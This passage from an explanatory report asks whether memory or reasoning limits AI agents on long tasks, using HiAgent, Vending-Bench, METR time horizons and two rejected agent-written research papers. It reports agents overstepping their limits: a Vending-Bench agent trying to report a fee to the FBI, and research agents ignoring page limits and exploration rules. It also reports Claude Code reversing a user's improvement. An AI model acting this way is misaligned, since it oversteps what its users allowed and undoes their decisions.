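The study counts this as an execution failure, much as Rahman and colleagues counted repeated commands as action faults. But an agent that checked its beliefs against what happened would have tried something else. The plan gives only three subgoals for a task of about seven actions, so the agent still has to make many small decisions about what to do next and whether the last action worked. The result is therefore evidence against poor high-level planning as the bottleneck, but much weaker evidence against poor reasoning in the broad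 sense.

Replanning after a failure seemed to help. The agent had one chance to build on what it had done or start over with a new plan. GPT-5-nano's success rate rose substantially, while Gemini's rose very little. Oddly, the new plans were less like the experts' plans. The share of expert steps missing from GPT-5-nano's PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%.

Aghzal and colleagues infer that plans made after exploring a site are easier to carry out, even if they look less like a person's. This is plausible, but the new plans may lack some of the experts' steps because of the agent's instructions. If the agent kept the old plan, it had to list only the remaining steps, so its new plan would look incomplete next to the experts' full version. Replanning also gave the agent a second attempt, and some of the gain might have come from trying again. The researchers didn't test a second attempt with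 the old plan.

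## Is the limit memory rather than reasoning?

A correct plan helps only while the agent remembers it, so some people blame poor memory for failures on long tasks. They make two different claims. The first is that agents lose track of what has happened within a task. For example, an agent might read an email saying that school closes early on Thursday and, 40 steps later, still book the dentist for three that day. The second is that agents don't learn from one task to the next, so an agent that has booked ten appointments for a family is no better at booking the eleventh.

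Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Anthropic, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel both make the second claim. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karpathy said that agents "don't have continual learning", so you can't tell them something and expect them to remember it. He also listed other weaknesses, including a lack of intelligence and trouble using computers.

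In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" but was impressed by how the models of the time reasoned, including how they noticed and dropped unproductive lines of thought. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, later agreed with him about continual learning, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

### Why a long run outgrows the context window

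A language model remembers nothing between conversations, so an agent needs some outside system to store information and return it later, as Downes (2026), in *What is agent memory?*, points out. Within a run, the simplest such system is a harness that sends the model the whole record so far at every step. If each step adds $m$ tokens, the record is $mn$ tokens long after $n$ steps, and the model has read a total of

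$$\frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens to get there. At 1,000 tokens per step, the record fills a 30,000-token window in 30 steps and a million-token window in 1,000. By then the model has read about 500 million tokens, mostly the same text again. Harnesses can reuse some of the computation, but the cost is still a reason to shorten the record early. The limit for leading models has been around a million tokens for the last couple of years, according to Lee, in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*.

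A model may fail to use text even when it fits in the context window. This may be because attention spreads over more text as the record grows, as Guo, Wu and Yiu argue. Training may also play a part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that a model may get worse at long contexts if its developer trained it only on shorter ones. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into it.

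An agent may also struggle to see that a piece of text is relevant. The school's email and the dentist's booking page don't mention each other, so an agent can have both in its context window and never connect them.

### What summaries, notes and retrieval lose

A harness that can't send everything has to choose what to leave out. These are the main options:

| Method | What the agent keeps | What it can lose |
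|---|---|---|
| Dropping the oldest text | The latest steps, word for word | Everything earlier |
| Summarising | The main points of the whole run | Details and reasons that seemed unimportant at the time |
| External notes | Whatever the agent wrote down | Whatever it didn't write down, or never reread |
| Retrieval (searching a stored record) | The full record, in storage | Anything the search doesn't find |

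Patel says that after Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, condensed a session into a summary, it would often reverse an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for the change. This isn't necessarily bad judgement, since an agent that finds odd-looking code and no reason for it may be right to tidy it up.

Retrieval can also return the wrong information. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* criticizes Claude's memory system for bringing up irrelevant facts about the user, such as a job search in an answer about fruit flies.

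Notes can go out of date. If an agent has noted that school ends at half past three, and later notes that it closes early this Thursday, it has to work out which note applies. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports a test in which the facts changed after the agent had stored them. An agent with no memory scored 0.31, while one that only added to its memory and one that overwrote old entries with new ones both scored 0.21. So a memory system can make an agent perform worse, which may be why *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (Martin, 2026) lists "repairable memory" among the things that long-running agents need.

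### HiAgent and the value of a shorter history

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiAgent*, kept the model the same and changed how much of its history it saw. They used GPT-4 Turbo, which is old by now, and stopped each run after 30 steps. The standard agent saw every earlier action and its result. The HiAgent version worked like this:

1. The model sets a subgoal, such as removing a flat tyre.
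2. It acts on that subgoal with all the details in view.
3. When it judges the subgoal complete, it replaces the details with a summary that includes whether the subgoal succeeded.
4. It can call back the details of an earlier subgoal, for instance to find out why it failed.

| Task | Success, standard agent | Success, HiAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 30% | 60% |
| Moving objects between rooms | 50% | 50% |
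| Changing a tyre | 10% | 60% |
| Mixing cocktails | 10% | 30% |
| Text adventure games | 5% | 10% |
| **Average** | **21%** | **42%** |

The average success rate doubled, while the text in the context window shrank by 35%. The standard agent had its entire history in view, so its failures can't have come from the harness dropping text. If memory was the problem, the agent was making poor use of text it already had.

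But HiAgent also makes the agent set subgoals, which is a form of planning. To test the effect of subgoals alone, Hu and colleagues told an agent on the tyre task to set them but left its full history in view. It succeeded 40% of the time, so setting subgoals accounted for 30 of the 50 percentage points that HiAgent gained on this task, and managing memory accounted for the other 20. Every success rate for the tyre task is a multiple of 10%, so there may have been as few as ten problems, in which case the gain from managing memory was two problems.

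A shorter history wasn't enough by itself either. Replacing each summary with just the agent's last observation cut success on the tyre task from 60% to 30%, below the 40% for subgoals with the full history. Removing the agent's ability to retrieve details lowered success from 60% to 50%. Some of HiAgent's advantage may also come from the step limit, because the standard agent used 26 of its 30 steps on average and may sometimes have run out.

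GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 jumped with a different harness, which is the best comparable evidence on a current model. But that harness kept more of the model's earlier work, while HiAgent showed the model less. Improving an agent's memory can therefore mean showing it more or showing it less, depending on what it already sees.

### How simulated businesses collapsed

HiAgent's tasks took at most 30 steps. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested much longer runs by having agents manage a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It emails suppliers, orders stock and tells a second agent to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each job is easy, but a run can last 2,000 messages and more than 200 simulated days.

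The harness showed the agent only the latest 30,000 tokens. To compensate, the agent could write and search notes, with no explicit limit on how much it stored.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, $2,218 in cash and stock across five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Every model had runs that collapsed.

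The collapses usually began the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent assumed the goods had arrived. It told the second agent to fill the machine and got an error, because the delivery would come later that day. The agent only had to wait, but it tried to solve a problem that didn't exist.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, mistook the continuing $2 fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. In another, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls in words instead of making them. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but recovered many messages later when it noticed the date on an email it had already seen.

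To find out whether memory was to blame, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model's 30,000-token window filled up with the average day on which it stopped selling:

| Model | Window full | Sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Day 51 | Day 102 |
| o3-mini | Day 52 | Day 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | Day 57 | Day 71 |
| GPT-4o | Day 50 | Day 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Day 47 | Day 50 |
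| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Day 33 | Day 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Day 111 | Day 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Day 9 | Day 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Day 32 | Day 8 |

The correlation between the two is only 0.167, and the paper concludes that memory limits don't cause the breakdowns. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the correlation rises to about 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. But even a high correlation would be weak evidence that memory is the cause, because a model that does more each day takes fewer days both to fill its context window and to run out of messages.

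More importantly, once a model's context window is full, its input stops getting longer, and forgetting begins because the harness starts to drop old text. If long input were the problem, performance should stop getting worse at that point. But seven of the nine models stopped selling after their windows had filled, which counts against long input as the cause and is what one would expect if forgetting contributed. Forgetting looks like a poor explanation only for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which typically stopped selling before their windows filled.

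Changing the size of the context window is a better test. Backlund and Petersson did this with GPT-4o mini, which did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 10,000. That suggests it wasn't limited by a lack of space in the window, though they ran each version only five times and results varied a lot between runs.

Agents with smaller context windows didn't use their notes noticeably more, even though they needed them more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never reread any of them. Writing the summaries may still have helped, as a chain of thought does. The human player noted only useful details such as suppliers' addresses and account numbers.

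Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since released Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and an Arena version in which several agents compete with one machine each. *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, argues that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. If an agent makes more money over a year, its profit doesn't show whether it remembered more or reasoned better.

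### Learning from one task to the next

An agent that remembered everything within a run would still start the next one with the same abilities. A model's knowledge and skills are in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these normally stay fixed afterwards. Updating them while an agent is in use is difficult. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on how agents might manage without such updates, notes that they usually cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning damages old abilities. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls this problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, but he has just co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually.

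Patel's main argument for changing the weights is an analogy with learning the saxophone. In the latest version, from Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), a student tries to play for the first time and then writes notes for the next student, who has never played either. That student reads them, tries to play, and adds to the notes. Patel argues that no matter how many students take part, none of them will play well on the first attempt. He thinks agents similarly won't do whole jobs as well as people if they can pass only text files from one session to the next.

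In June 2026 he considered the obvious objection that if a new employee needs six months to become useful, six months of experience could be put in the context window. He replied that a record that grows with every user isn't practical, and that people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it to new situations. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues instead that context and good memory systems can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes. It is fairly confident of this but isn't based on a thorough review of the literature.

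Karpathy's recent work on memory uses text files. In April 2026 he published a design for an "LLM wiki", which R&D World's *Is Karpathy's viral LLM wiki helpful?* describes as a set of linked pages that a model keeps up to date. When a new source arrives, the model revises the relevant pages and flags contradictions, instead of searching raw documents for every question. After a month with such a wiki, R&D World's writer found that maintaining it took about as much time as it saved. The design is consistent with what Karpathy said about continual learning, because a wiki stores knowledge rather than the kind of skill Patel's saxophone students lack.

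Karpathy also compared what is in a model's weights to a hazy recollection of something you read a year ago, and what is in its context window to working memory. For a fact like the school's early closing, an agent is better off with the email in its context window than with a vague trace of it in its weights. Changes to the weights would matter more for things that are hard to write down, such as how a parent likes their emails to sound.

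The lack of continual learning could well explain why agents struggle with whole jobs, but it less convincingly explains why an agent fails at step 60 of a single task. Patel finds that models adapt within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its first few suggestions are bad, but later ones improve once it has seen how he rewrites them. He complains that the model loses this improvement when the session ends.

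His evidence comes from more than 100 hours of trying to build tools for his podcast, not from an experiment. A proper test would compare how the same agent does on a series of related tasks with updated weights, with written notes and with neither. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does, in any office work.

### Can memory and reasoning be separated?

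Deciding what to write down and when to look it up takes judgement, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failure to read its notes could count as a failure of either memory or reasoning. The share of failures attributed to memory differs widely between TRAVERSE, HORIZON and LongDS-Bench, perhaps partly because they classify such cases differently.

Suppose an agent needs an earlier fact. It has to record the fact, look it up at the right time and use it correctly. If the chances of these are $w$, $l$ and $u$, each given that the previous step worked, the agent gets it right with probability

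$$w \times l \times u$$

With invented values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the product is 36%. A harness that automatically shows the agent the right note raises $l$ from 0.5 to 1 and the product to 72%. A model that reasons better might remember to look 90% of the time, which gives 65%. Both repairs fix the same fault, so it makes little sense to ask whether the fault was one of memory or of reasoning. To identify the bottleneck, we can compare how much each repair adds.

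If a new memory system raises success while the model stays the same, the model could already reason well enough to do the newly solved tasks when it had the right text in its context. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is an example. HiAgent's 20-point gain on the tyre task is a less clear one, because the model itself had to judge when a subgoal was complete and write the summaries.

HiAgent also shows how a memory problem can look like poor reasoning. Agents sometimes attempt impossible actions, such as taking something out of a closed container, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the model's poor reasoning. But in the block-stacking task, fewer than 10% of the standard agent's actions after step 20 were possible, while the same model with HiAgent stayed above 80%. Only unfinished runs get that far, so these figures may come from a few hard problems. Still, a gap this large suggests that the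 cluttered history caused many of the mistakes.

If a change to memory doesn't help, memory may still be the limit, because the change may have been a poor one. For example, a larger context window gave GPT-4o mini more text to read but didn't help it find what mattered.

The late deliveries in Vending-Bench are harder to blame on memory. The agent knew it had ordered the goods and had just seen the error. It needed to consider that the delivery might be late and check again that evening, which is reasoning in the broad sense. Better feedback could also have prevented the mistake. If the supplier's email had given the time of delivery as well as the date, the agent would have had less to work out.

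## Have models that reason better completed longer tasks?

If poor reasoning keeps agents from finishing long tasks, models that reason better should finish longer ones. They do, by a wide margin, but developers also changed much else about those models while teaching them to reason.

### How models learned to backtrack

Language models used to be bad at correcting themselves. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models by having them review their own answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. The models struggled to fix their mistakes, and sometimes their answers got worse.

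Developers have since turned to reinforcement learning. They give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths problem or a coding task with tests. The model attempts it many times, and training makes the text of successful attempts more likely and that of failed ones less likely. The model can learn to backtrack this way without being shown how.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attempts a problem 100 times. In 20 attempts it stops partway, doubts a step and reworks it, and 12 of those (60%) end in the right answer. Of the other 80 attempts, 32 (40%) do. A common method scores each attempt by how much its reward $R_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, exceeds the average reward $\bar{R}$:

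$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$$

The average score here is 0.44. Attempts with reworking average 0.16 above that and the others 0.04 below, so training pushes the model towards reworking its steps. It also discourages pointless doubt, because the model gets no reward when it abandons a right answer.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in all major general-purpose models. The old weakness hasn't gone completely, since most of the models that Sun and colleagues tested got worse at choosing an agent's next action when they reviewed their choice unaided. But agents are often in an easier position than the models of 2023, because they can see from a failed command or test that something is wrong.

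### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

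The researchers paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and recorded how long they took. They then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times in five.

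A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these 50% horizons:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
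| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. By early 2026, the best models were completing some of the hardest tasks in its suite. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long those would take a person. She doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

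In November 2026, METR published results from a harder suite, which added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to The Information, as relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

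### Was it the reasoning?

Kwa and colleagues credit the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, better logical reasoning and better use of tools. Part of the evidence is a comparison of failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated a failed action | 12 | 2 |
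| Gave up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **31** | **32** |

Repeating a failed action is a very clear failure to revise, and it fell from 39% of failures to 6% with o1. The samples are small, but a drop that large is unlikely to be chance. The actual improvement is larger, because these are shares of failures and o1 failed less often overall.

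Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. That is also a misjudgement of how a task is going, so o1 may have partly replaced the error of persisting too long with that of quitting too soon. But the tasks o1 failed were harder than those GPT-4 failed, which may have made giving up more likely.

Time horizons were growing long before developers trained models to reason. Kwa and colleagues estimated that GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. GPT-4's was four minutes, which is about seven doublings in four years, or one every seven months. Growth was hardly any faster from GPT-4 to o1, with a doubling about every six months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, horizons doubled about every three and a half months. Even at the bottom of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, the doubling time was under five months.

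So training in reasoning can't explain the whole trend, but it could explain why the trend sped up. Model size is a weaker explanation for the recent gains. Bengio and colleagues say the big improvements on maths and science tests in 2025 came mostly without larger training runs.

The models may simply have gotten better at software, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Reinforcement learning on coding problems teaches a model both to backtrack and to code, and METR's original tasks were mostly software tasks that a program could score. Ord similarly argues that reinforcement learning works best on tasks like these.

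The harness changed too, because METR chooses one for each new model and adjusts it on a separate set of tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* mentions that METR slightly modified its usual harness for o1, so even the step to the first reasoning model changed both the model and the harness.

Researchers can isolate the effect of reasoning by varying how much of it the same model does. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, where Claude Opus 4.8 attempted two research projects, first without reasoning and later with a lot of it. Without reasoning, the agents skimmed the literature, wrote unintelligible papers and stopped days early. With it, they read and wrote much better but still failed in the same basic ways. The researchers also revised the harness between the two rounds, so reasoning may not explain all of the improvement.

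GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a cleaner comparison, since only the effort setting changed. More effort raised the score a lot with the harness that discarded Astra's earlier reasoning, but hardly at all with the harness that kept it, where the score was already close to 100%. How much extra reasoning helps an agent therefore depends on what else limits its performance.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

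If agents fail because of plain unreliability, the risk of a fatal mistake should be about the same at every moment of a task. Ord (2025) assumes this in a model that is the continuous version of the basic formula for compounding errors.

Let $\lambda$ be the chance of a fatal mistake per minute of human working time. The chance of getting through $t$ minutes without one is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The 50% horizon $h$ is where this equals one half, so $\lambda = \ln 2 / h$, and

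$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete half of its two-hour tasks, a quarter of its four-hour tasks and an eighth of its six-hour tasks. Setting $P(t)$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80} = h \log_2(1.25) \approx 0.32\,h$$

Measured 80% horizons are shorter than a constant risk of failure would predict. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum comments, relays METR's estimates for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18. On METR's older task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant risk, Opus 4.5 should have completed 94% of 27-minute tasks instead of 80%.

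Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton's model adds a second number, $k$:

$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

If $k$ is 1, the risk of failure is constant, and if $k$ is less than 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values around 0.6 for both old and new AI agents, which makes the 80% horizon about 0.15 times the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's ratio between the two horizons would require a $k$ of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate for it was close to those for the other agents. Ord is puzzled by this and suspects noise in the data.

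The value for people was even lower, about 0.37, which would make their 80% horizon a twentieth of their 50% horizon. So a wide gap between the two horizons isn't in itself a sign that an agent lacks some human ability.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same gap. Suppose the agent's risk of failure is constant within each kind of task, but 60% of tasks are of a kind for which its 50% horizon is 18 hours, and for the other 40% it is 30 minutes. Then

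$$P(t) = 0.6 \times 2^{-t/1080} + 0.4 \times 2^{-t/30}$$

with $t$ in minutes. This gives 80% success at 27 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes, the same as METR's figures for Opus 4.5.

The average risk of failure also falls during a task, from about 1% per minute at the start to 0.16% after two hours. This is because the agent has failed most of the hard tasks by then, so nearly all the runs still going are on easy ones, not because the agent has become more reliable.

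METR's results for GPT-5 provide some direct evidence of such a mixture. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded in half of its attempts at the mixed tasks, two thirds of its failures were on tasks it never completed. METR runs each task only about six times, so some of these patterns will be luck. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time has a 53% chance of succeeding six times in a row.

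Still, random slips can't easily explain why an agent fails a task every time. The agent more likely lacks something the task requires, such as a skill, a fact or the ability to see that its approach is wrong.

The tasks may also explain part of the gap. Human working time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, but the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both fall in that range.

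Nobody knows even roughly how long a task models can complete when they have to be right almost every time. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but the 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, is one-twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's.

### Two rejected papers

METR's original tasks have clear goals and a program to check the result, while much real work has neither. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, particularly where feedback was unclear or the agent had to search for information. But performance was improving at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks.

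The new suite also includes tasks that need judgement, such as designing tests of AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The article also says that METR now rates models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago, so work can presumably meet the bar without being useful.

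Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended work in much more detail. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how to control the personas that language models take on, and the other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles what a model was built for. For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a computing budget to write a paper, which the original authors then reviewed.

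The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments. They needed help with only one technical problem, a bug in the harness. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the lack of a real contribution and the impenetrable writing.

The persona agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It got some positive results from the first one and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours. With 110 hours left before its original deadline, it settled on writing a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

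Both agents had plenty of warning, because they sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This copy never recommended acceptance in as many as 15 rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the human authors. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have given the question to a fresh copy with none of the failed work in its context, but rarely did.

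This is close to what the bottleneck claim describes. The agents constantly fixed small mistakes, and one ran a test that overturned its own main finding, but neither started again with a new approach. Weak feedback doesn't explain this well, given the reviews. Neither does a lack of time or money, because both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

Memory problems may have contributed. The agents increasingly ignored their instructions, such as the page limit and the rules on how long to explore, and Kirgis and colleagues blame this partly on information lost when the harness condensed the record. A bug also wiped the agent's context 14 times in one run and five times in the other. But the papers from the two runs were about equally bad, so the resets probably weren't decisive.

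More willingness to revise wouldn't have been enough, though. These agents abandoned their *ideas* too quickly, after testing them on small or artificial datasets that couldn't show whether they worked. An agent that started again and tested its next idea just as badly would have dropped that one too. The agents first lacked the ability to design a good test, which is part of reasoning in the broad sense but is a different skill from noticing that a plan has failed.

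The researchers disagree about what went wrong. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame poor judgement or an inability to let go of an early belief. The agents also had to hand in a paper and couldn't just report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results.

The study covered only two questions, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, so it doesn't show how often agents would fail like this. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But another run on the table question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, went wrong in similar ways. That agent found a better, real-world dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left to test its best candidate properly.

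The AI reviewers might help train better agents. If a model can tell good research from bad, its verdicts could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, as the verdicts of answer-checking programs do in maths. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether this would work, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

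OpenAI's figures cover far more work than two papers do, but in much less detail. The company uses an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them and how long each task would take a person. The rising success rates described at the start are from these estimates.

Agents do much worse by this measure than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that they reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, where the figure allows for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure.

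Part of that gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR times skilled people who are new to a project. Kwa and colleagues found that such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix the same problems. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the project, adjusting for that difference would shrink a 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. The rest could come from messier tasks, weaker feedback, a lack of background knowledge or poor reasoning.

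The breakdown by type of work doesn't clearly show that reasoning is the bottleneck either. TechRadar reports that between August and October 2026, agents succeeded at 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. If they could do the engineering but not the thinking, they should have done worst at analysis. But researchers may be giving agents only the simpler analyses, and TechRadar also reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments.

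People also do much of the planning themselves. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning made up very little of the text its agents produced, so the agents mostly succeeded at tasks that someone else had chosen and defined.

Even so, over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. That fits the idea that agents can't get themselves back on track, but OpenAI doesn't break down the interventions by type. A researcher might have made up for poor reasoning by telling an agent that its theory was wrong, or might only have given it a missing password or changed their mind about what they wanted.
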